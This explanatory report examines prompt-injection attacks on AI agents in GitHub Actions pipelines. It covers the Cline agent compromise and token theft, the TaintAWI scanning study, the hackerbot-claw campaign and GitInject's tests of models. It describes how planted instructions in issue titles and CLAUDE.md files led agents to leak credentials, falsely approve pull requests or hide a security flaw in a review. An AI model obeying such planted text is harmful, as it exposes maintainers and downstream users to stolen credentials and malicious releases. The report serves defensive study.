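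Any workflow in a repository can access the repository's cache, even if the workflow file doesn't configure caching. Cline's issue workflow ran on the default branch, so it shared cached files with the job that published nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the agent's job could plant altered files in the cache. The nightly job would later load them and run the attacker's code in the same job as the publishing credentials.

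A nightly release packages the newest code for people willing to test it. Cline's nightly jobs had credentials for npm and for the two stores that distribute its editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX. Khan found that the workflow for production releases didn't use the cache, but the nightly credentials could publish production versions too, so production releases were still at risk.

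Cline's nightly credentials could also publish production releases because of how the extension stores and npm grant access. Both stores tie a token to a publisher, and the same publisher owned Cline's nightly and production extensions. On npm, a maintainer can restrict a token to a single package, but Cline released nightly and production versions of its command-line program under the same package name. Giving the credentials different names in GitHub's settings would not have changed what a thief could publish.

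Cline told Khan on February 10 that its production release process required a maintainer's approval, and that this had "helped reduce exposure". The requirement could stop an outsider from using Cline's production workflow, but anyone with a publishing token could bypass it by sending a package to npm from any computer.

The date library's maintainers could check for the same fault by starting with the credential that publishes their package. They would list the jobs that can use it, then look for anything those jobs load that another job could have written. If they started with the issue-sorting agent and its permissions, as most reviewers probably would, they could easily miss the connection between the agent and the credential.

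### The token that stayed active

On February 9, Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team checked its work on npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed the warning on. Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked all the old tokens and had audited every release from December 21 to February 9 without finding an unauthorised one. It said users didn't need to do anything.

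The audit may well have been correct, but it couldn't settle whether the warning was true, because a stolen token doesn't appear in a project's release history until somebody publishes with it. Cline needed to test whether the old token still worked. The anonymous person turned out to be right that an npm token was still active. The Open VSX part of the claim remains unproven, since Cline says it had replaced that token properly and later found no unauthorised extension releases.

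At 3:26 AM Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the npm token to publish `cline` 2.3.0. By then, Cline no longer had an issue-sorting agent to attack. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) is slightly misleading in describing someone exploiting "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had removed that flaw on the day of the disclosure, but a token stolen earlier would still have worked. Snyk, a security company, discloses a partnership with Cline.

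Cline compared the unauthorised package with version 2.2.3 and found that the program itself was byte-for-byte identical. The only changes were the version number and an instruction that made npm also install OpenClaw. The VS Code and JetBrains extensions were unaffected.

StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for software releases, flagged the package 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026) writes in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the new version looked suspicious because a user account had published it by hand, whereas GitHub Actions had published earlier ones. It also lacked provenance, a signed record that links a package to its source code and the workflow run that built it.

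One company's monitor detected the package early, but the package stayed available. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 AM and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30. It also revoked the right token that day.

| Period | Length | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| December 21 to February 9 | 50 days | Any GitHub user could send instructions to the agent |
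| January 1 to February 9 | 39 days | The agent kept running after Khan had reported it |
| February 9 to February 17 | 8 days | The agent was gone, but the npm token still worked |
| February 17, 3:26 to 11:30 AM | About 8 hours | People installing Cline's command-line program could get version 2.3.0 |

### How many people installed it?

The usual figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from StepSecurity and is plausible for a package this popular. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, counts 418,545 downloads of all versions in the 30 days to February 17, or about 4,650 per eight hours on average.

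Some headlines counted each download as a compromised computer, including LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which took its title from a blog post on grith.ai. One developer may download a package several times, and a CI pipeline may download it on every run and then discard the machine, so the number of affected computers could be well below 4,000. The headline also presents the issue title as the proven cause.

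Some independent evidence suggests that the package had an effect. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations on February 17.

### How did the thief get the token?

Cline has confirmed that its agent was vulnerable and that an unauthorised person published version 2.3.0 with a token Cline had failed to revoke. In its post-mortem, Cline explains how an attacker could get from the agent through the cache to the publishing credentials, but it doesn't state that whoever stole the token took this route.

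Other accounts differ in how far they go beyond this. The Hacker News described the same route and wrote that "this is exactly what happened", but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody had publicly confirmed the exact method of theft. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent and the cache. SafeDep's wording fits the public evidence best, although that evidence points strongly towards the agent.

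Khan kept checking Cline's build records after making the report, and noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release jobs between January 31 and February 3. The failures matched a known sign of cache tampering. Khan thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but couldn't be sure or tell whether the person responsible was a criminal or another researcher.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used a public archive of GitHub activity to uncover an earlier event, a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened on Cline's repository on January 28 (UTC). The issue's title contained an instruction for the agent, apparently copied from Khan's tests. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed its title, then opened and closed several more issues over the next few days.

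This was 12 days before Khan's article, so the article can't have given the attacker the idea. But anyone could have read the test issues in Khan's public copy of the repository from January 2. Bargury concluded that the attacker had found them. The Register (2026) quoted Khan, who denies testing on Cline's real repository, as also saying that "a different actor" had found the tests and used them to attack Cline and obtain its credentials.

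The dates are consistent with a connected series of events: a hostile issue on January 28, failures in the nightly jobs from January 31, a claim to have working credentials on February 10 and an unauthorised release on February 17. However, public evidence doesn't show that the agent followed the instruction, that the token left the nightly job, or that one person was behind all four events.

Bargury nevertheless has "high confidence" that an unknown person other than Khan opened the issue, stole the credentials and later published the release. Bargury also thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in return for rewards. The account that opened the issue had recently probed a test repository that, according to Bargury, the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The payload looked harmless, which also fits this theory. But a bug hunter could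 have proved the flaw by showing Cline the token, without installing software on strangers' computers.

Khan's use of a public copy was probably a mistake. Fendley and colleagues tested similar attacks on other projects' workflows in private copies, which kept their test issues out of view. But Cline's faulty workflow file was also public, and somebody else might have recognised the problem without Khan's help. Cline had also had the report for 27 days when the hostile issue appeared. If it had removed the workflow in that time, there would have been no agent to follow the issue's instructions.

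### Was the OpenClaw package harmless?

Cline calls OpenClaw a legitimate open-source project and says that it "does not pose a security risk". The advisory on OSV rates the incident's severity as low. But a separate OSV entry, *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), lists the same release as malicious. The two entries can be consistent, because a package can install something without the user's permission and still do little damage.

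Likhith considers OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install on somebody's computer. It is designed to run with terminal access and full disk access, and it can keep a service running in the background after a restart. An attacker who gained control of that service could run commands and read stored credentials, which on a CI runner might include cloud credentials and GitHub tokens.

Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, took a milder view. The release had put OpenClaw on the computer but hadn't installed or started the background service, and Plate thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Likhith also mentions a severe vulnerability in OpenClaw, but it affected versions before 2026.1.29. The unauthorised release fetched the latest version in mid-February, so a new installation should not have had that flaw.

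Two days after the release, Microsoft warned that OpenClaw had limited built-in security controls, could download and run outside code, and acted with whatever credentials it had. TechRadar reported that Microsoft advised against running it on ordinary personal or work computers. These warnings are about running OpenClaw, and they don't show that an installed but inactive copy harmed anyone. They do make Cline's unqualified statement about security risk hard to defend, because a user who found the program and started it would have taken on those risks.

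The companies' advice to users reflects this disagreement. Everyone recommended removing OpenClaw and updating Cline. Snyk also told users to replace any credentials that were accessible on the affected machine, but Plate saw no need to. Plate's advice seems reasonable if OpenClaw never ran. Someone who finds it running, or can't tell whether it ran, would be safer following Snyk's.

Bargury questioned the low severity rating and called the incident "as high as it gets", without giving a reason. The rating mostly reflects what the release did to users, but the thief could have used the same token to publish a version that stole passwords. A working token for the editor extension would have been even more dangerous, because the extension had more than five million installations, many of which would have updated automatically.

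### What Cline changed

| Change | Link it removes |
|---|---|
| Removed the agents that sorted issues | A stranger's issue can no longer direct an agent with a shell |
| Stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials | Files planted by another job can no longer enter a release job through the cache |
| Publishes to npm only through GitHub Actions with a short-lived OIDC identity | The project no longer keeps an npm token that a thief could use days later |
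| Tests whether a revoked credential still works, or checks its fingerprint | Deleting the wrong token no longer looks like success |

Cline made the first two changes on February 9. Either one would have blocked the suspected route if Cline had made it before the attack, but neither helped once somebody had the token. The last two changes deal with stolen credentials, and Cline made them only after the unauthorised release.

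Cline had already at least partly adopted OIDC, which npm calls "trusted publishing". Plate found from the package records that Cline had turned it on without turning off the older, token-based method, so the stolen token still worked. npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting the older method once trusted publishing is in place.

Sources differ on how long Cline had used trusted publishing. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases had come through it, whereas Cline told Khan on February 11 that its own organisation's accounts had published every npm version since December 21. Cline may have worded this loosely. If Likhith is right, users could have taken the missing provenance on version 2.3.0 as a warning. Few people check provenance by hand, and Plate points out that a project can have hundreds or thousands of indirect dependencies, so package managers would need to check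 it.

Cline's published changes do not include separate identities for nightly and production releases. Khan had recommended publishing nightly versions under a different package name on npm, with credentials that worked only for that package, and under a different publisher in the extension stores. Without this separation, someone who took over a nightly job in another way might still be able to publish a production version while the job ran. The post-mortem mentions OIDC only for npm. For the extension stores, Cline says it replaced the tokens and is looking for more secure alternatives.

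The changes have minor drawbacks. Release jobs without a cache have to download their dependencies again, which Khan estimates takes a few minutes. Maintainers also have to answer new issues themselves, at least for now. Cline says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

Besides the four changes, Cline said it was setting up a formal process for handling vulnerability reports, to address the 39 days in which Khan's report went unanswered. The process would include deadlines for responding and someone to monitor both Cline's security inbox and the private reports it receives through GitHub.

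## How many pipelines are exposed, and how many have been attacked?

Cline's workflow file was public for the whole time its agent was open to strangers, so anyone searching GitHub for risky settings could have found it. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of search for their May 2026 study, using a scanner they built, TaintAWI, on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 public repositories. It flagged 519 workflows as letting an outsider's text steer an agent or a later step that uses a model's answer. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and confirmed 496. Other people had already reported 153 of these, which were still unfixed, and the other 343 were previously unknown.

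### How the scanner follows a stranger's text

TaintAWI uses taint analysis, a method of tracing untrusted data through a program to see where it ends up. It reads workflow files without running them. On the date library's issue-labelling workflow, it would work like this:

1. It marks every event field an outsider can write, such as an issue's title and body, a branch name or a commit message.
2. It follows those fields through variables and scripts, and from one step or job to the next.
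3. If a field reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, it records the prompt-to-agent pattern. If a model's answer goes on to reach a step that changes something, it records prompt-to-script.
4. It discards the finding if a check keeps outsiders from starting the run.

The scanner needs a list of which inputs to each action are prompts and which outputs come from a model. The researchers used a language model to compile this list from the documentation and code of 1,033 actions. They then checked a random sample of 100 actions by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries.

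TaintAWI found only 89 of the 496 cases when the researchers stopped it from following text between steps and jobs. A maintainer who looks only at the step that calls the model could therefore miss the fault too. Scanning the whole collection took about 12 minutes on one server.

### Most cases involve a model without tools

Issue titles or bodies were a source of the untrusted text in 429 of the 496 cases (86.5%), while pull requests were a source in 50. This is consistent with GitHub withholding credentials from ordinary `pull_request` runs from forks but not from workflows triggered by issues.

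In 419 cases (84.5%), the text could do damage through a later script (the prompt-to-script pattern). In 103, a stranger could use it to steer an agent that had tools (prompt-to-agent). Twenty-six cases had both patterns and are included in each count. One action, GitHub's AI Inference, accounted for 393 cases (79.2%). It sends a prompt to a model and returns text, so it can't produce the prompt-to-agent pattern. The number of cases with only the prompt-to-script pattern is also 393, so these are almost certainly the same workflows.

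The headline total therefore combines two different problems. Each share below is an action's confirmed cases divided by the number of workflows in the collection that use that action.

| Action | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share | Built-in caller check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
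| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The two actions that check who started the run have the lowest shares. Some of the difference may come from how people use the actions, because a project that wants a one-line summary of every public issue will probably choose a simple text action and let anyone trigger it. Copying also affects the shares, since 93 of the 519 flagged workflows come from GitHub's old template for summarising issues.

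Only 21 of the 1,033 actions had an explicit way to control who could call them. Most users face less risk than this suggests, because 301 of the actions didn't use a language model, and the two large actions with a check appear in about 43% of the workflows. Users of less common actions are still at risk, because the maintainers have probably left access control to the person writing the workflow, and few of those people add any.

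Before it took such checks into account, TaintAWI had found 881 workflows with a path from an outsider's text to a model's prompt or a later script. In 362 of them (41.1%), an effective guard blocked the path:

| Guard | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Only the action's own check | 306 |
| Only a check written into the workflow | 27 |
| Both | 29 |

Workflow authors had therefore written an effective check of their own in only 56 of the 881 workflows. Wang and colleagues conclude that action developers should make access control the default. That seems right, because a vendor can protect thousands of projects by changing one default, even if their maintainers never read its security page.

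But "effective" here describes only how a workflow is configured. The scanner assumes that the action's check works as documented, though Claude Code Action's check admitted every GitHub App until January 2026. The scanner could therefore have counted a workflow as guarded even if it was open to an outsider who knew of such a flaw.

### What the 3.7% figure measures

The 496 confirmed cases make up 3.7% of the 13,392 workflows. That percentage doesn't apply to CI pipelines in general, because every workflow in the total already used an action that the researchers had identified as possibly AI-assisted. They started with the AI category of GitHub's marketplace, added eight actions from keyword searches, and looked for public workflows that named any of them.

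The confirmed cases make up 0.6% of the 78,477 workflow files in the same 10,792 repositories. The percentage for GitHub as a whole would be lower, because the sample included only repositories that used one of the selected actions and left out projects without any AI in their pipelines.

The collection also leaves out several kinds of pipeline that may well be exposed. It excludes forks and private repositories, and the study didn't examine pipelines on GitLab or other CI services. The main count covers only workflows that call one of the selected actions directly, so it could omit workflows that start an agent from the command line.

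The mix of agents has probably changed as well. The collection has 5,212 workflows that use Claude Code Action, whereas Isbarov and colleagues counted about 30,300 files naming it in September 2026. The two searches may have counted differently, so the gap doesn't measure growth. But if Claude's action now makes up a larger share of the total and still has few confirmed cases, the overall percentage would be lower today even if nobody had fixed any workflows.

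A maintainer learns more from the share for the action they use than from the average. About half of the workflows that used GitHub's AI Inference were confirmed cases, compared with about 0.8% of the others. Maintainers who use AI Inference therefore have good reason to check their workflows today.

#### What "exploitable" means

Wang and colleagues call the 496 cases exploitable "under our threat model". A reviewer confirmed each case by showing that text from an outsider with no special access could reach the model or a later step without passing an adequate check. This doesn't mean the researchers attacked 496 projects, or that the model in each one would have followed an injected instruction.

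Not every case puts a credential at risk. Operations that change something on GitHub appear in 391 cases, ranging from adding a label to editing the project. Shell commands or other tools appear in 307. OpenAI's issue labeller is among the confirmed cases, although the likely damage there is a wrong label. Readers can't tell from this study how many workflows would let a stranger publish a release.

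Some of the workflows may never have worked. Of the 343 new cases, the researchers prioritized disclosing the 187 whose repositories had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or a successful workflow run. The other 156 had neither, and could be abandoned experiments or new projects that people may start using later.

Even so, the list includes some prominent projects. The 496 cases come from 440 repositories with more than 421,000 stars between them, although Codex alone has about 75,000. OWASP had a faulty workflow in the repository for its mobile security testing guide, and has fixed it.

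Of the 187 priority cases, 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a vulnerability, so the researchers asked the maintainers to set one up before sending any details. They reported the other 85 formally. When they wrote the paper, they had received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. These replies support the researchers' judgement, but the maintainers who chose to answer may not be representative.

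#### What the scanner missed

TaintAWI also misses some faults. To estimate how many, the researchers checked 100 reports from each of four other scanners, all for workflows that TaintAWI hadn't flagged. They found 13 real faults among the 400 reports.

The four scanners produced about 5,800 reports beyond the confirmed cases. If the rate of 13 in 400 held for all of them, and no two tools flagged the same workflow, TaintAWI would have missed about 190 cases. The tools surely flagged some of the same workflows, so the real number among these reports is probably lower, though the rate may differ between tools. The method can't reveal a fault that all five scanners missed.

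TaintAWI starts its analysis from the fields in GitHub's event record. By design, its count excludes faults that start from an instruction file that arrives with a pull request, or from an issue that the agent fetches after the run begins. Claude's action can fetch discussions in this way, so the action's 0.2% share is best read as a minimum.

### How other scanners compare

Wang and colleagues ran four existing tools on the same collection. The open-source Prompt Injection Scanner and a set of rules from Aikido look for prompt injection in workflows. The research tool Argus and GitHub's CodeQL trace untrusted data in ordinary workflows. Neither Argus nor CodeQL was designed to find prompt injection, so the researchers specified which inputs were prompts.

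| Scanner | Workflows flagged | Confirmed cases covered, out of 496 | Share of the 103 prompt-to-agent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 76% |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 74% |
| Aikido's rules | 1,658 | 73 | 71% |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 64% |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 100% |

The third column overstates TaintAWI's coverage because the 496 cases came from its own reports, which guaranteed it a perfect score. It missed 13 cases in the sample, so it would have scored lower against a list built from every tool's reports.

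The last column is fairer to the four older tools, though it has the same bias. These tools found between 64% and 76% of the cases in which an outsider's text reaches an agent with tools, and none of the prompt-to-script cases. All four stop at the prompt and don't follow the model's answer into later steps. The researchers could have given Argus and CodeQL rules for following it, but chose not to because those rules were their own main contribution. The comparison is good evidence that following the answer matters, but weaker evidence that TaintAWI is better at everything else.

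The tools also differ in how many false alarms they raise. Of the 400 sampled reports from the other tools, 387 were not cases of this fault under the study's definition. Some of those may have pointed to ordinary security problems that deserved attention, particularly those from the two general tools. But a volunteer would have to read about 30 reports for each real case of workflow injection, and would probably give up before finding one.

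In July, after the comparison, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026) announced a query that detects untrusted text reaching a model's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. The query covers JavaScript and TypeScript programs, but workflow files are written in YAML, so it is unlikely to find the faults in the study.

On October 28, 2026, GitHub also began a preview of code scanning for AI applications. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, this scanning detects risks in AI applications and agents, such as indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives through material the model reads. It has its own setting, and turning on GitHub's more general AI scan of pull requests doesn't turn it on.

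The general scan has two limits that would matter to the date library. It skips pull requests from forks, so it wouldn't examine Ana's, and its findings can't block a merge. But it doesn't load custom instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, so the author of a pull request can't use those files to instruct the scan to overlook problems. GitHub describes these properties for the general scan, and they may not all hold for the new one.

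Before relying on the new scanner, maintainers can put an old copy of a faulty workflow, with no real credentials, on a branch of a private test repository and see whether the scanner reports it. A workflow that passes a model's answer to a later script would be an especially useful test, since the older tools failed to trace that step.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The number of faulty workflows doesn't show how many people are trying to exploit them. Reports of attacks are also easy to misread because they can group very different events together. In a demonstration, researchers try an attack to report it, as Aikido did with PromptPwnd. In an attempt, somebody attacks a real project, but there is no evidence that the attack succeeded. Confirmed execution means the attacker's code or instruction ran. Confirmed harm means it led to a stolen credential or an unauthorised change to the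 project or its releases.

One campaign in early 2026 involved all of these except demonstration. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a GitHub account of that name that searched public repositories for faulty workflows and attacked at least seven projects between February 21 and March 2. The account called itself an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the attacker used OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline package had installed on users' computers a few days earlier.

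It is unclear how much a person guided the attacks. Sharma treats the campaign as the work of an autonomous bot, and *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), a March 1 warning to open-source projects, also calls it autonomous. An account's description of itself is weak evidence of autonomy. The attacker's ability to try many projects quickly and revise failed attacks is what matters to the targets. On awesome-go, a popular list of Go software, the first four attempts failed and the next two worked, all within 18 hours.

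Sharma's totals for successful attacks vary between four, five and six out of seven, apparently because some of the evidence is indirect. The results for each target are more useful:

| Target | What the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Code in a pull request, run with a write token | Confirmed execution, with a reported token theft |
| Akri | A changed script that anyone could start with a comment | Confirmed execution |
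| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | A branch name that the workflow treated as code | Probable execution |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | File names that the workflow treated as code | Probable execution |
| Ambient Code's platform | An instruction file for a reviewing agent | Attempt, which the agent refused |
| Trivy | Code in a pull request, run with access to secrets | Confirmed harm |
| RustPython | A branch name that the workflow treated as code | Partial execution, but the attacker's program didn't run |

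"Probable" means that Sharma inferred execution from the workflow's log. The evidence in Microsoft's case is persuasive but not conclusive. A step that should have finished almost instantly took more than two and a half minutes, and a later workflow received corrupted data.

Datadog found malicious issues and pull requests in two of its public repositories, while Sharma lists only one. Datadog says the campaign confirmed that its existing controls worked and led it to strengthen them. Its developers fixed the affected workflow within nine hours, mainly by restricting who could start it, passing outsiders' text as data, and reducing the job's permissions.

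The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. A workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger ran the attacker's code, which stole a personal access token. Unlike a job token, a personal access token is tied to a user's account and doesn't expire when the job ends. Nineteen minutes after the run, the attacker used the stolen token to push a commit. According to Aqua Security, the attacker also made the repository private, deleted years of releases, and published a suspicious file to the Open VSX store as part of Trivy's editor extension.

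The attack on Trivy did not depend on a mistake by an AI agent in its pipeline. Six of the seven attacks relied on faults that security researchers had described before AI agents were common in CI. The pipelines either ran a fork's code with credentials or pasted an outsider's text into a shell command. AI may have helped the attacker find these faults, but removing a project's own agents would not have changed its exposure to these six attacks.

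### The attempt to steer a reviewing agent

Ambient Code was attacked differently, through a workflow that used Claude to review every pull request, including those from forks. The workflow ran under `pull_request_target`, copied the fork's files onto the runner, had permission to change the repository's contents, and used a setting that lets any GitHub user start the agent. Anthropic's harness printed a security warning about that setting but kept running.

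The attacker opened a pull request that replaced the project's `CLAUDE.md`. The new file contained instructions for the agent to add a line to the project's front page, commit the change, and post a comment saying the pull request was approved. A second pull request had the same aim, but its instructions were written to look like the project's normal review guidelines.

The logs show that the agent loaded the outsider's file as project guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both times and posted reviews that warned the maintainers about the injection and advised them not to merge. Sharma could reconstruct the model's reasoning because the workflow published a full summary of the run, even though the maintainers had turned off detailed output in the log. RyotaK had already identified this kind of public summary as a way to leak credentials.

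Claude had a second defence besides its detection of prompt injection, although Sharma writes that detection was the only defence that held in the campaign. According to the same article, the workflow let the agent run only four commands, for reading pull requests and issues and for posting comments. Even if the file had persuaded Claude to change the front page, Claude would have had no permitted command for doing so.

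But the agent could post comments, so the restriction wouldn't have stopped the false approval. The project depended entirely on the model to resist that part of the attack. If a maintainer had trusted the agent's comment and merged the pull request, every later Claude session in the repository would have loaded the attacker's instructions. This was attempted judgement manipulation, and limiting the agent's tools does little to prevent it when the agent's whole job is to give an opinion.

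Sharma published the account at StepSecurity, which sells a tool that blocks unexpected network connections from runners. Sharma claims that every attack in the campaign depended on contacting the attacker's domain. That is plausible for the six conventional attacks, but the attacker asked Claude to make a commit and post a comment, both on GitHub. A network filter that allowed the agent to do its normal work would have let both actions through.

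BoostSecurity also linked the campaign to a throwaway account that had tried the same injection technique a month earlier on a New Relic test repository. Bargury had found that the account behind the hostile issue at Cline had also probed a New Relic test repository. The two attacks could be connected, but it is equally possible that several people practised on a well-known public target, and BoostSecurity found some signs that pointed to security training.

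### Larger campaigns that didn't need an agent

On September 1, 2026, somebody posted shell commands to dozens of projects in less than an hour. The security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, according to a report in The Register summarised in Owen's *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (2026). Jornal 24 Horas' *Ataques em massa miram repositórios no GitHub; 61 atingidos em 1 hora* (2026) adds that 67 of them appeared within 43 minutes and another six soon afterwards.

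Each post contained a command hidden in an HTML comment. The command could run only if a workflow inserted the post's text directly into shell code. A workflow could have this fault without using AI, so the campaign isn't evidence of 61 attacks on agents.

The 61 repositories received a post, which is all that "hit" means in some headlines about them. Of at least 83 attempts in the campaign, Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two, and couldn't say whether any code had changed. No harm has been confirmed. The true number of executions may be higher, because people outside a project can see only some of what its workflows do.

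In a far larger campaign in November, attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* also describes the campaign. Harm is confirmed in more than 1,800 of the targeted repositories, or about 3%, where the malicious program ran and took CI secrets and cloud credentials (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*).

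The attackers spread the program with stolen tokens, so they could act as people whom some projects already trusted. A check for write access wouldn't stop an attacker who controls a maintainer's account, including when the attacker uses that account to ask an agent to do something.

### How many attacks have targeted agents?

Known hostile attempts to steer an agent in a project's pipeline are few compared with these campaigns. Apart from the two pull requests at Ambient Code, the best-documented case is Cline, where harm certainly occurred and the agent very likely played a part in it. Microsoft found an agent proposing hidden code on a fork of a documentation project, which counts as confirmed execution without reported harm. RyotaK also mentioned attackers exploiting variants of Anthropic's example workflow but did not say how many projects they had reached.

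Most of the other published successes are demonstrations. Researchers have shown repeatedly that the attacks can work on real workflow designs, so the small number of known incidents is only weak evidence that pipelines are safe. Attackers may find it easier to use stolen accounts, or the old workflow faults that so many projects still have. An agent is also less predictable than a shell command, which makes it less convenient to attack across thousands of repositories at once.

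The known incidents are also likely to be the ones that were easy to notice. hackerbot-claw put its name on its pull requests, and Claude exposed the attack on Ambient Code in public comments. Somebody had deleted the hostile issue at Cline, and it came to light only when Bargury searched an archive of GitHub activity. To find out whether anyone has tried to steer their agent, maintainers should therefore compare its past runs with the issues and pull requests that started them, and look closely at any run whose issue has since changed or disappeared.

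## Do newer models resist these attacks?

Published tests suggest that newer models refuse most instructions planted in an issue or a pull request's description. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, spotted and refused the planted instructions both times the hackerbot-claw account tried to steer Ambient Code's reviewing agent. But newer models are less dependable when the instructions arrive in a file such as `CLAUDE.md`, and few of the tests took place in a real pipeline, so the date library's maintainers still have reason to worry about triggers and permissions.

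### How GitInject tests an attack

The most direct evidence comes from GitInject, the framework that Isbarov and colleagues built to run attacks in live workflows. Each test has four steps:

1. GitInject creates a public repository and adds a workflow, some source code and any secrets the workflow needs.
2. It puts the attack text in an issue, a pull request's description or a file that comes with the pull request.
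3. It submits the issue or pull request, and GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project.
4. It checks the result and deletes the repository.

Where possible, GitInject checks the repository for the result of an attack, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction can't distort that check. Judgement manipulation leaves no trace in the repository, so the researchers had to assess the written reviews instead.

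The researchers wrote eleven attack scenarios to steal credentials, corrupt a review, reveal private information or run up the project's bill. They tested four families of agent (Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline) and ran each attack five times per model. Not every scenario suits every agent. They tried 23 combinations of scenario and agent on GitHub, and in 15 of them the attack worked on at least one model.

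The triggers used in these tests limit how far the results apply to attackers without write access to the repository. The Gemini tests used `pull_request_target` instead of Google's default trigger, while the Claude and Codex reviews kept `pull_request`, which normally withholds the provider's key and write access from forks. The pull-request results therefore apply to projects that have relaxed those protections to get automatic reviews, and to contributors who can push a branch to the repository itself. The tests also assume that no maintainer has to approve the run.

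### Results by model

The table leaves out the attack on the project's bill and the tests of Cline.

| Model | Attacks in issue or pull-request text that worked | Instruction-file attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
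| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text of an issue or pull request. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, resisted neither of the two attacks it faced. It was also the model used in one of the Cline tests, in which an issue got the agent to list its owner's private repositories in a public reply. The two Gemini Flash models kept their credentials safe, but a description persuaded them to approve a bad change.

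The instruction-file attacks were much more successful. One attack stole a credential and the other corrupted a review, and both worked on seven of the nine models. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them. These were the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models the researchers tested, which suggests that newer models are improving. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model they tested, followed both files.

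All the Claude models in the table reviewed pull requests through the same workflow, as did all the GPT models, so the workflow doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 did better than Sonnet 4.5. Isbarov and colleagues can't say whether the cause was greater ability, different training or a different system prompt. They also consider two attacks per model too few to establish a trend.

Better models offer little protection against the attack that runs up the project's bill. The attacker submits a very long pull-request description, and the project pays the model's provider to process it even if the model refuses the request. One such pull request cost $1.11 when the model wrote the long answer requested, and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred would cost at most about $111, so for most projects the attack is more of a nuisance than a disaster.

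### The same words in a different place

To test whether the instruction-file attacks worked better only because their wording was more persuasive, the researchers put the same instructions in a pull request's description and ran them on the same model in the same workflow. Seven models had followed both instruction files, which gave fourteen comparisons. In ten of them, the attack worked only through the instruction file. In the other four, which involved GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, it also worked through the description.

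A second control for the review attack showed that Claude could spot a planted weakness and that a `CLAUDE.md` instruction file kept it from reporting the weakness. The pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens in a way that could let an attacker guess them by timing the responses. Claude noticed this when the pull request contained no instruction file. When the pull request also included a `CLAUDE.md` telling reviewers to ignore that kind of problem, Claude described the comparisons as appropriate and raised only points unrelated to security.

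The exact wording of the attacks had little effect on whether they worked. The researchers had another model rewrite both attacks in ten ways and tried every version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 attempts through the instruction file worked, and all 20 through the description failed.

A maintainer therefore can't infer from a model's refusals in one place how it will behave in another. The same study found that some workflow changes blocked attacks that the models had followed.

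It is less clear why Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. A request to publish a credential is suspicious whoever makes it, so a careful model might refuse it even from a maintainer. An instruction to leave something out of a review is harder to judge, because it may be genuine. A model that readily ignores such instructions would be safer against this attack but more annoying to work with. Isbarov and colleagues don't report whether these two models also ignored genuine instructions.

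### GitLab and Hugging Face

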